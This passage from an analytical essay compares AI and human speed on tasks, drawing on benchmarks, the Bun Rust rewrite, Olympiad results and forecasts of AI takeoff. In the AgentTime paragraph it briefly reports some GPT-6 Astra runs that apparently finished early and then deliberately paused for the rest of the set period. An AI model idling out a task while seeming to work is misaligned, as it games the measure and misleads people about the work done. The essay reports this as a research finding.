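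Liu and colleagues also say that their argument is limited to the hardest cases of a problem, and that most cases that come up in practice may be easier to divide. An approximate answer may also be good enough. For example, an engineer who wants to know the pressure of a gas doesn't need to follow every molecule.

Many short chains of thought, working separately, can fail even on a problem that cooperating workers could share. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle with two separate paths of equal length. The solver gets a shuffled list of the links and has to say which of two end points is on the same path as the starting point. In the paper's simplified model of reasoning, each step looks up the neighbours of one point. With paths of 100 links, 99 steps always give the right answer, but a chain of 49 or fewer steps does no better than a coin toss, and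 neither does a vote among a thousand such chains.

They tested small models they had trained, and a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on a related puzzle in which the paths also branch. In part of the range they tested, when the chains were slightly shorter, the models needed many more of them to reach the same accuracy.

But workers who exchanged results could solve the first puzzle quickly. They could join neighbouring links into stretches of two, then join those into stretches of four, and so on, covering all 100 links in seven rounds. The puzzle is therefore hard for separate chains but not inherently sequential. A well-organised team of agents could do much better on such a problem than the same number of agents working alone.

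### Equal computation or equal time

Researchers usually compare methods that generate the same number of tokens, which favours one long chain if each of its tokens is more useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, also measured how long each method took. They had a model with 32 billion weights solve competition mathematics problems either in one chain of up to 8,192 tokens or by a majority vote among shorter chains. To reach the same accuracy, the single chain needed about a ninth as many tokens, but majority voting was 1.6 times faster.

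The vote was faster because a single chain leaves most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle. Running 16 chains at once took almost no extra time and raised accuracy by nearly 10%. Running 64 raised accuracy only slightly more, and each pass took a little longer. This advantage depends on spare capacity. A provider whose chips are already busy with other customers would have to add hardware or slow somebody down.

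*UniT* (2026) found a similar pattern with models that generate and revise images. Refining images step by step gave better results with the same amount of computation, while making separate images took less time.

One long chain of reasoning isn't always better than several separate attempts that use the same total computation. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared fresh attempts with a model that revised its answer up to 40 times. For the same number of tokens, the fresh attempts were much more likely to include a right answer. But repeated revision is a rather weak form of sequential reasoning, because a model may keep its first mistake.

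A provider could also start several chains at once and accept the first to finish, which would save time and might improve accuracy. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) had models answer the same question several times. On mathematics problems, the shortest chain was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points depending on the model. The longest chains did worse than randomly chosen ones.

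This is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that its model improved as its answers grew longer. Hard questions need more reasoning than easy ones, but among several chains of reasoning on the same question, the longest is often one that went wrong.

### Faster researchers or more of them?

Some people expect the speed of each copy to matter more for research than the number of copies, because new ideas build on the results of old ones. If a thousand copies suggest a thousand experiments and the laboratory can run only ten at a time, most of the suggestions will have to wait. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the serial scaling hypothesis, similarly call for processors that do each step faster as well as more steps at once.

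The argument for running more copies rather than faster ones is that research usually has many open questions at once, and slower copies are cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast service offers up to six times the speed at six times the price per token. At full speed, a fast copy therefore does six times the work of a standard copy, but an hour of it costs as much as an hour of 36 standard copies.

Suppose a project has 50 rounds, each round depends on the one before, and each idea takes a standard copy one day to investigate. With ten ideas per round, ten standard copies finish in 50 days. One copy running six times as fast takes 83 days and costs six times as much in total. With three ideas per round, standard copies still need 50 days, but the fast copy finishes in 25. With fewer than six ideas per round, one fast copy finishes sooner than any number of standard ones.

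A laboratory with enough money could also run ten fast copies on the ten-idea project and finish in a little over eight days, if it didn't have to wait for experiments. Speed therefore matters most for the few projects that all other work is waiting on. For the rest, more copies produce more results for the money than faster ones. The claim that speed matters more is convincing for a single line of research in which each result determines the next question, but much weaker for a whole field.

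### When search makes a system slower

Suppose a model needs five minutes for one ordinary attempt at a job that takes an expert an hour, and it can match the expert only by using 1,000 times as much computation. The time it takes depends on how it uses that computation:

| Use of the extra computation | Time, before checking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate attempts | 5 minutes |
| 100 attempts, each 10 times as long | 50 minutes |
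| 10 attempts, each 100 times as long | 8.3 hours |
| One chain 1,000 times as long | 3.5 days |

All four cost about the same, though very long chains cost somewhat more per token. The first is 12 times faster than the expert and the last is 83 times slower.

Repairing software that has good tests may be near the top of the table, because the tests can identify one successful attempt among many failures. A long argument in which each conclusion depends on the one before is nearer the bottom. Problems can also move down the table as they get harder, because separate attempts eventually stop finding new solutions and only longer reasoning helps.

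The top row also depends on running 1,000 copies at once. With only 20 copies, the same attempts would take 50 rounds and more than four hours, so a shortage of chips can make even a perfectly divisible search slower than the expert.

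## How long do AI systems take over work that people can also do?

The examples so far have mostly used assumed timings. Measured timings are harder to find because many tests record only whether a system succeeded. The best-known result given in hours, METR's time horizon, measures how long tasks take people, not the model.

### The time horizon counts human hours

METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. This figure refers to how long the tasks take people. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, which is the first point in METR's (2026) list of the measure's limits. The model could spend 20 minutes or six hours on a task that takes a person nearly five hours, and its time horizon would be the same.

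For most of the tasks, METR gets the human time by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. It then averages the times of the successful attempts. Agents attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates their success rate to the human time. The calculation doesn't use the agents' own running time.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, and it gives two reasons. Many agents write code much faster than engineers do. They also take fewer actions, because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

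The human times may make the agents look faster than they are. METR's contractors were new to each task, and someone who already worked on that code would probably need less time. If a contractor takes two hours, the regular engineer one hour and an agent 30 minutes, the agent is four times as fast as the contractor but only twice as fast as the engineer. Other choices make the agents look slower. For example, METR leaves out failed human attempts, and including them would make the tasks look longer.

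The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for cybersecurity tasks. This trend also measures the difficulty of the tasks. Such tests often limit tokens rather than hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, in which each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The running time can't be worked out from such a budget, because a model reads tokens much faster than it writes them.

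### Few steps or fast steps

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed people and agents on the same tasks from several occupations. On the tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or roughly one for every 28 that a person took. Each action therefore took the agents about three times as long on average, so they were faster overall only because they needed far fewer actions.

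An agent that has to click through a website can't skip so many steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, gave eight models 153 everyday online tasks, such as placing an order or applying for a job, on live websites. People took a median of 4.4 minutes. Each run by a model had a limit of 30 minutes, and these are the results for six of the eight:

| Model | Tasks completed | Minutes when it succeeded | Minutes when it failed |
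|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 18.2 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 7.3 | 3.1 |

All eight models took longer on the tasks they completed than people typically took on the whole set. This comparison probably favors the models, since the tasks they completed were likely the easier ones.

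The gap is wider on very short tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on single parts of a screen interface. The fastest combination of model and method took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest took 21.5 times as long, averaging 72 seconds per success, which implies that the person took a little over three seconds. With the two most efficient ways of showing the page to the agent, agents typically took the same number of steps as a person, so most of the delay in those cases must have come from each step taking longer.

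Stronger models haven't removed this problem. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tested recent agents, including GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that continue while the agent is thinking. In games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72% of the time, and the best agent 31.7%. But on web tasks with unfamiliar rules and detailed instructions, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. The agents could take in the instructions quickly, while people may have needed longer.

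Slow steps matter less on long jobs if the agent needs relatively few of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes computer tasks that would take skilled users more than two hours. On about 43% of those tasks, agents used an average of 301 to 450 steps. At the intervals measured in Realtime-Bench's games, 450 steps would take between 22 and 83 minutes. An agent that is 20 times slower than a person at clicking a button could therefore be faster over an afternoon's work. But this estimate combines results from two different tests, and most of the two-hour tasks were also hard for the agents.

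### Failures and checking

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a third of the website tasks. If it had a one-in-three chance on every attempt and somebody noticed each failure immediately, it would fail twice, on average, for each success. Two failures of 9 minutes each and a success of 11.6 minutes add up to about 30 minutes, nearly seven times as long as a person takes.

In practice, a model would never complete some tasks, however often it tried. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A second attempt is likely to change the outcome only on the rest, where its results varied.

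Failed attempts can be quick or slow. GPT-5.4 typically gave up on a website task after about three minutes, having used the browser only four times, while GLM-5's failed attempts usually ran until the time limit. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of how well agents analyse images from biology, runs with very low scores took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs with good scores. But among runs on the same task, longer runs scored no better or worse than shorter ones. The low-scoring runs were probably longer because hard tasks take more time and agents fail them more often. If so, a comparison that includes only successes leaves out many of the jobs on which the agent is slowest.

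Running time can also include time when an agent does nothing. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to work for a set period. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent seemed to finish early and then deliberately paused.

Most of these comparisons also leave out the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work. Suppose an agent does an hour's work in 10 minutes, but an expert needs 5 minutes to explain the job and 20 to check the result. The job takes 35 minutes in total, so the agent's speed advantage falls from 6 times to 1.7 times. METR warns that nobody can convert a time horizon into a gain in research speed without measuring this extra time, for example from screen recordings.

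### Two hours, eight hours and thirty-two

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. It compared agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. The problems have scores instead of a simple pass or fail, so METR could compare what people and agents achieved in the same time:

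| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high |

The agents, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than the experts. They progressed quickly at first but then improved little, while the experts kept learning from their results.

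The agents' speed advantage therefore depended on the target score. They reached a modest score much faster than the experts, but even with 32 hours they did not reach some of the high scores that the experts did. This is the reverse of the pattern in the website tests, where the agent loses time on every click and people have the clearest lead on the shortest tasks. In RE-Bench, the agents lacked the ability to make good use of extra time.

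Newer models have made progress on longer tasks, including those of the length at which the agents of 2024 fell behind the experts. METR's time horizon, which is based partly on RE-Bench problems, was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and more than twice that for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A time horizon also doesn't show how an agent's score rises from hour to hour, so it can't show whether a newer agent would still lose its lead over the experts in a 32-hour contest.

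### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a programming language called Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did it:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write the rules down.
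2. He tested the process on three files.
3. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and another made the corrections.
4. The copies fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling, and then worked through the failing tests until the program passed on all six platforms.

Rewriting Bun in Rust with AI took 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the program to start and pass its tests.

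Nobody has done the same job by hand, so there is no measured human time. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has a reason to overrate Claude's work. But his guess doesn't look inflated, because each engineer would have had to translate, debug and test about 700 lines every working day, which is fast even for a mechanical translation. On his estimate, Claude and one supervising engineer worked 33 times faster than the team would have. If the team had needed only three months, Claude and the engineer would still have been about eight times faster.

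Much of that gain came from running many copies. The project produced 690 million output tokens, and Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. At the released model's speed of about 68 tokens a second, one copy would have needed 117 days just to generate that many tokens. Sumner estimated that one engineer would have needed three years. A single copy might therefore have been up to nine times as fast as one engineer, though waiting for tests would have slowed it down.

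The project was also unusually well suited to AI. The copies could work on many files separately, and Bun already had tests with more than a million checks. Few companies could specify a year's work so precisely in advance. Even these tests missed some faults, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), all since fixed. The code also went through 11 rounds of security review after he merged it into the main version.

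Anthropic began using the new version in Claude Code, its coding tool, on 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his copy in July and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been fully released. If the job was finished only once customers were relying on the result, it took 45 days instead of 11. A human team would also have needed time for checks, so a year might be too short for it as well.

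### Why faster text shortens a job by less

Amdahl's law limits the gain from generating text faster, just as it limits the gain from running more copies. In the formula, the share of time spent generating text replaces the share of the work that can be divided, and the speedup in generating text replaces the number of copies.

The earlier estimate that about 12% of the time went on waiting used OpenAI's figure of 14 times faster text and Cerebras's figure of 5.6 times faster tasks. The estimate is valid only if both companies compared Ultrafast with the same slower service. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* states that Ultrafast produces up to 14 times as many tokens per second as Standard mode. Er reports that Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with and without Ultrafast, at the same medium level of reasoning, but does not name the service used for the slower runs. It was probably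 Standard, since those runs were labelled simply "GPT 5.6 Sol".

The result changes if that is wrong, or if the text didn't reach its maximum speed:

| Assumption | Speedup of the text | Share of time spent writing | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mode, full Ultrafast speed | 14 | 88% | 8.7 |
| Standard mode, Ultrafast slower than its maximum | 10 | 91% | 11.5 |
| A fast mode 1.5 times the standard speed | 9.3 | 92% | 12.5 |
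| A fast mode 2.5 times the standard speed | 5.6 | 100% | no limit |

The last row would hold only if the tasks involved no waiting, which is implausible for creating documents with software tools. The first row is the natural reading of the published figures, but 14 is a maximum, so the ceiling could well be somewhat higher than 8.7.

In the first row, the next increase in speed would help much less than the last one did. Going from 14 to 28 times the standard speed would raise the speedup of the whole job only from 5.6 to 6.8.

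The roughly sevenfold speedup that Er reports on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't test this estimate, because it compares Ultrafast with a different model, Claude Fable 5, which may have written a very different amount of text.

Writing can take up a much smaller share of the time in a large project. The Bun project took 11 days and involved 117 days of writing, which would come to less than two days if spread evenly over 64 copies. Instant writing would then have shortened the project only to about nine days, a speedup of 1.2. Writing probably took up a larger share than this, because Sumner ran 64 copies only at the busiest times, but he also describes substantial delays from other causes. Some tests took more than a minute each, a single slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times after running out of disk space.

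Developers can reduce such delays. Sumner told the copies not to run slow commands, and had the compiler check each part of the program once per round instead of letting every copy run its own check. The ceiling in Amdahl's law applies to a given way of working, so removing a delay raises it, but faster chips alone don't remove these delays.

### Were the first successes slow?

AI systems were slow when they first reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. They solved one within minutes but took up to three days over the others. A contestant who divides the time equally has 90 minutes per problem, and three days is 48 times as long.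 People also had to translate the problems into a formal language before the systems could start.

AlphaProof was slow partly because it kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. Much of this work had to happen in sequence.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems within the contest's time limits, enough for a gold medal. The slow period in this contest lasted at most a year, and perhaps less, since the contest is held only once a year.

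Google got there by using a different method rather than by running AlphaProof faster. Deep Think reasoned in ordinary language and explored several ideas in parallel, so it needed neither a formal translation nor days of extra training. The formal approach was still slow in 2025. Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance that writes proofs for a computer to check, worked on that year's problems for three days and reached a silver-medal score.

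The version of Google's Deep Think that reached gold-medal level was not much faster than the human contestants. When Google released a faster version to subscribers in August 2025, it said the gold-medal version could take hours on a hard problem. The faster version reached only bronze level on the same contest in Google's own tests.

OpenAI's o3 had a different kind of difficult start. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In December 2024, ARC Prize published two results for a preview of o3:

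| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | about 330,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | about 57 million | 13.8 |

The second result passed the organisers' 85% target. It used about 170 times as many tokens as the first but took only about 11 times as long, because many of the attempts could run at once. People usually take a few minutes per puzzle, so the preview was about as fast as a person, or faster, when it got the lower score, and a few times slower when it got the higher one.

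The cost was much further from human level. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, and it later estimated that the 87.5% result had cost about $4,500 per puzzle. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, which ARC Prize described as a 390-fold improvement in a year. The time can't have fallen nearly as much, because a 390-fold reduction from 13.8 minutes would leave about two seconds, enough to generate only about 120 tokens at 60 tokens a second.

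AlphaProof's first success was thus very slow, while o3's was mainly very expensive. This fits how the systems worked. AlphaProof had to learn from one round of proofs before it could attempt the next, but o3's attempts were largely independent. Like o3, Deep Blue avoided a slow start, in its case by using expensive hardware built for chess.

Two or three cases can't establish how often AI systems are slow when they first succeed at a task, and published results may underrepresent slow successes. DeepMind announced a result that had taken far longer than the contest allowed, but a company whose system needs three days for an hour's work may wait until it is faster before announcing anything. Most tests also limit time or tokens. If an agent could have finished one of the website tasks after two hours, a test that stopped it after 30 minutes would have recorded a failure.

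## Would the first human-level systems have a large speed advantage?

Steve Newman, a software engineer, made the case for a slow start in 2023, in the discussion under his essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He took one reader to be assuming that developers could build human-level systems far faster than people, and then use them to build something better still. Newman asked why that speed should exist early on. His argument has four steps:

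1. The best models of the time, such as GPT-4, were not drastically faster than people.
2. Until models reach human level, developers will spend most of their gains from chips and algorithms on capability, not speed.
3. Reaching human level may take methods such as tree search, which slow a system down.
4. The first human-level systems may therefore have no large speed advantage, and become fast only later.

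Newman called it "quite possible" that developers would have to accept slower systems for a while. He didn't claim that they certainly would.

### Are models still only as fast as people?

Newman was right about GPT-4, which by Steinhardt's measure then wrote about as fast as people think. But GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was about three times faster, and the strongest models of 2026 write four to six times as fast as GPT-4 did then, even in standard service.

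The first step holds only if we measure how quickly systems finish tasks instead of how quickly they produce text. Agents are still slower than people at ordering something from a website, though they are often several times faster at programming. Programming is more relevant here because Newman was asking how fast AI systems could improve AI, and the evidence on programming is against him.

### Do developers put capability first?

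Developers have already made models faster since GPT-4, but when speed and capability conflict, they seem to choose capability. For example, GPT-6 Astra's standard service is slower than that of the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol.

Steinhardt expected companies to keep models comfortably faster than their customers can read, and saw little practical benefit in going beyond about five times human speed. That was reasonable when people read everything a model wrote. Now a model may reason for thousands of tokens before it answers. Customers don't have to read those tokens, but they do have to wait for them, so companies can profit from producing them at hundreds of tokens a second.

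A developer can also offer the same model at more than one speed, as OpenAI does with its Ultrafast service for Sol. Newman's second step is about right for the cheapest way of running a new flagship model, but much less accurate for the fastest.

### Does reaching human level require a slow search?

AI developers have mostly chosen long chains of thought over the kind of tree search Newman had in mind, but both take time. His third step therefore depends on how far extra thinking can raise a model's ability, whichever method is used.

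A developer of the forecasting model at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may progress, doubts that extra thinking can raise a model's capability very far. He compared models on METR's tasks as they used more tokens. GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take a person about 10 minutes, while GPT-5 got beyond two hours. He concluded that no practical amount of extra thinking would let GPT-4o catch up on the harder tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4o to reason at length. But it suggests that most of the progress to human level will come from better models, leaving a smaller gap for extra thinking to close.

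Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument from human experience in the discussion of *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post about long chains of thought. If a capable person can solve a problem in a month, a less capable person who has failed at it for 20 years is unlikely to succeed after 40. If models are like people in this respect, a model that can solve a hard problem at all will do so without taking extremely long.

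Another participant objected that doubling the time is a poor test, because results improve with the logarithm of thinking time. He thought the proper question was whether someone who fails in 100 months could succeed in 10,000. Nobody knows, since 10,000 months is more than 800 years. He added that a whole career on one problem is less than 1,000 times as long as two hours' thought, but a career of 80,000 hours is 40,000 times as long. Human experience therefore covers a wider range than he allowed, which gives Nesov's argument some support. The argument's weak point is the comparison with people, who get bored, forget, and can't be trained on millions of their own attempts.

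If the first systems do start slow, the slow period could still be short. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil suggested that the computing power a program needs to match the best people may fall so steeply that the program soon goes from much slower than people to much faster. AI's results at the Mathematical Olympiad fit this suggestion, going in a year from a silver medal that took three days to a gold within the time limit. Erdil's suggestion is consistent with Newman's view that speed would come later, but it makes Newman's argument less important, because a slow start that lasts a year gives people little time to prepare.

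The reader who prompted Newman's question replied that speed might not be necessary. A system that thinks at human speed could still combine the skills of several professions, work without getting tired, and cooperate with copies of itself that have no agendas of their own. Newman's argument doesn't apply to these advantages.

### Broader systems take slower steps

Erdil also had a more general reason to expect slow systems. A program that does one simple thing can be extremely fast, but serial speed tends to fall as developers build systems that handle a wider range of harder tasks. Computers' speed lead over people is far smaller in writing than in arithmetic. A system that could do everything a skilled person does would handle a still wider range of tasks, so if this pattern holds, its lead should be even smaller.

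Steinhardt's timings show the same thing within one family of models. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, wrote about 31,800 tokens a minute. The largest, with 12 billion, was about 170 times bigger and 18 times slower, at 1,800 tokens a minute.

These comparisons use models available at the same time, on the same or similar hardware. The pattern has not held from year to year, since today's models are much broader than GPT-4 and also faster. Erdil's rule is therefore less useful for predicting whether the best system of any year will be slower than a person than for predicting that it will be slower than simpler systems from that year.

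*COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* argues for a slower "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it. If performance rises with the logarithm of the computation used in training plus the logarithm of the computation used in thinking, every further gain requires several times more computing power. The first human-level systems would then be expensive to run, so developers could not suddenly have millions of them. Developers would also have early warning, because they could learn roughly what their next model will do by giving the current one 100 times more thinking.

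"Slower" is a confusing word here, as readers of the post complained. It means the transition takes months or years instead of hours or days. The transition might well begin sooner, because a developer that can make a model more capable by letting it think longer doesn't have to wait for a larger one.

One critic pointed out that the argument assumes no big improvement in methods. If each tenfold increase in computation brings one more step up in ability, a new design that is 100 times more efficient brings two steps at once, without any new chips. Ordinary progress is slow because ability grows only with the logarithm of computation, and this makes such a discovery more valuable. A system that reasons for a long time could also help to find one. The post's argument therefore describes what happens if methods improve gradually, as they mostly have so far, but it can't rule out a jump.

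### The case for a fast start

Nesov replied to Erdil that people and machines should be compared only on tasks that both can do, preferably the harder ones. A calculator is faster than GPT-4 at arithmetic, and in early 2024 language models were 10 to 100 times faster than people on the tasks they shared. Nesov expected a similar lead in research if a later model could do it on its own.

He later estimated that large models were 300 times faster than a person. The models wrote about 100 tokens a second, while a person producing one token a second for eight hours a day would average a third of a token a second over the whole day.

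One token a second is typing speed, though. At 8.4 tokens a second, the figure for inner speech, the model's lead falls to about 36 times. Both estimates of the lead assume that the model needs no more tokens than the person. If it needs 36 times as many to do equally good work, it has no lead by the lower estimate.

Nesov accepted this, and wrote that if AI systems needed extensive search on top of a language model to do research, one could predict that they would *not* speed up history. They might be slower than people at the hardest tasks and faster at easier ones, as old chess programs were. He and Newman agree about how such systems work but disagree about how much extra thinking the first human-level ones will need.

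Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ten ways to make models faster that developers had barely used. Some of them reduce the number of steps:

- Programming languages designed for models would let a model write a whole program in far fewer tokens.
- A developer could prune a model's wasteful reasoning and train the model to do more of it internally, in a few forward passes.
- While a user considers a question, the system could already work out its response to each likely answer.

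Others make each step faster, for example by merging several layers of the network into one wide layer, running chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, or building the weights into the circuits. Gwern started from a programming task that a model with 70 billion weights finished in 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens a second. With every improvement combined, Gwern would not have been surprised if the same task took 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster.

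That is a guess about what engineers could eventually achieve, and several of the methods require a finished model. Engineers can't wire a model's weights into a chip, for example, until training has set them. The list is good evidence that a slow system wouldn't stay slow, but it is evidence for a fast *start* only where a developer has already used these methods on earlier models. Much of that preparation is under way, since the hardware behind OpenAI's Ultrafast services would be available for a new model of a similar design.

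Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who now leads the AI Futures Project, thought the most important point was that companies can buy speed, as Steinhardt's rule implies. A company can run most copies of its AI cheaply and pay for speed only on the few tasks that delay everything else. On those tasks, Kokotajlo expected systems to think more than 100 times faster than people.

Services on sale in 2026 partly support Steinhardt's view. But the largest gain, Sol's speedup of up to 14 times, came from specialised hardware, because delays between ordinary chips limit how far his rule applies. If a human-level system took 100 times as long as a person in standard service, it would still take about seven times as long after a 14-fold speedup. Paying for faster service can turn a modest speed advantage into a large one or offset a modest disadvantage, but it can't offset an enormous disadvantage.

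### What forecasters expected

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 is the most detailed. His median was that models would write five times as fast as people think, and he gave a 50% chance that the figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times. He had spent more than ten hours on trends in model size and chip design, and was still very uncertain whether larger models would slow generation more than better hardware would speed it up. He calculated that a developer could make a model 25 times faster still, or 125 times human speed, at five times the price per token.

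Steinhardt's forecast of token speed has turned out too cautious, since leading models had already passed his median by 2026. The forecast is a weaker guide to how quickly models finish work, because he equated one token of a model's text with one token of a person's thinking. He also guessed that in 2030 models could work for only several human days before someone had to reset or redirect them.

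He also estimated how much work such a model could do in total:

1. With the computation that trained GPT-3, a developer could run the model for 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> forward passes. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of human thought.
2. GPT-3 was four times larger than it should have been for its training budget, and a model of the right size would give four times as many years.
3. By 2030 he expected training runs to use about 33,000 times as much computation. Running costs rise only with the square root of that, so the number of years grows about 180-fold, to 2.5 million.
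4. He reduced this to 1.8 million, mainly because developers might run short of text to train on.

At five times human speed, each copy does a year's work in 2.4 months. Rose Hadshar, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to picture 1.8 million years of work done in that time. It would take about 40 million people working 2,000 hours a year, which is more than all the world's software engineers (around 30 million) and close to Germany's labour force. She also looked at Steinhardt's estimate that the copies could together learn as much in a day as a person does in 2,500 years. That is about a third of the studying that all the world's PhD students do in a day.

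These comparisons require more chips than they seem to. Steinhardt assumed that training would take up to 1.2 years, which means the chips used for it could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Working around the clock, those copies would match about 6.6 million people, not 40 million. Doing all 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips.

The problem is worse at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt wrote that 360,000 copies could each do a year's work in three days. This would take no more computation than the training run, but finishing in three days would require about 150 times as many chips. The chips used for training could run only about 2,400 copies at that speed.

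Newman calculated a smaller number differently in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He assumed that a developer would devote twice as much computing power to AI research as OpenAI then used for ChatGPT, enough to serve 200 million users. If each used it for one minute a day, about 140,000 would be using it at any moment, so the developer could run that many AI researchers at human speed (he also used a rounder figure of 200,000). Because they would work about four times as many hours as people and waste less time, he estimated that they would be equivalent to perhaps a million people. This estimate doesn't assume that any of the AI researchers would think faster than a person.

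The other forecasts assume faster copies:

| Forecast | Speed of each copy, relative to a person | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Newman, first human-level system | 1 | 140,000 to 200,000 |
| Steinhardt, 2030 | 5 | 300,000 on the training chips |
| Steinhardt, 2030, at five times the price | 125 | 2,400 on the training chips |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | 10 to 100 | millions |
| *AI 2027*, system of September 2027 | about 50 | 300,000 |

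In 2024 Amodei explained his range by pointing to the speed of the models then in use, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He thought the effects of larger models and faster chips on speed had roughly cancelled out until then. That is a sound basis for predicting how fast a system will handle text, but it leaves open how much text the system will need to do a task.

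*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-writers published in 2025, describes AI running at 50 times human speed. By Steinhardt's measure, that is about 420 tokens a second, which is between the speeds of Astra and Sol in Ultrafast service. The scenario's forecasters also defined an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", which must finish programming tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, whatever its speed in tokens. Forecasts of when this milestone will arrive therefore exclude slow systems by definition.

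The AI Futures Project's later model uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, a system that could replace an AI company's whole programming staff and that meets a condition on efficiency. In a hypothetical example from the developer who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, one system can do the work in 2031 but only at enormous cost, and a practical one arrives in 2035. The model would date the milestone to 2035, so a slow, expensive period could come before the forecast date without making the forecast wrong.

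### A worked scenario

How these arguments combine is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the first human-level system does a job that takes an expert one eight-hour day, on these assumptions:

- It needs 2 million tokens in sequence, including failed attempts.
- The standard service writes 40 tokens a second and the premium service 300, much like Astra's.
- It spends 30 minutes waiting for tools, whichever service it uses.
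- Each year, the number of tokens needed falls to a quarter, and both services become 1.5 times faster.

Two million tokens is a guess, with some evidence to support it. Rewriting Bun used about 920,000 output tokens for each day that Sumner estimated an engineer would have needed, though many copies wrote them in parallel. The fall to a quarter is based on MIRI's comparison of models on science questions and assumes that training computation grows tenfold in two years. The gain in serving speed is in line with the gains since GPT-4.

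In standard service, the system writes for 13.9 hours and waits for half an hour. If it and the expert both start at nine in the morning, the expert finishes at five and the system at about 11.20 that night. The premium service finishes before half past eleven in the morning. The speed advantage then develops as follows:

| | Tokens needed | Standard service | Premium service |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2,000,000 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
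| After one year | 500,000 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| After two years | 125,000 | 9.0 | 14.5 |

So Newman and his critics could both be right about the same system. It is slower than a person at the ordinary price, faster at a high price, and much faster at either price two years later.

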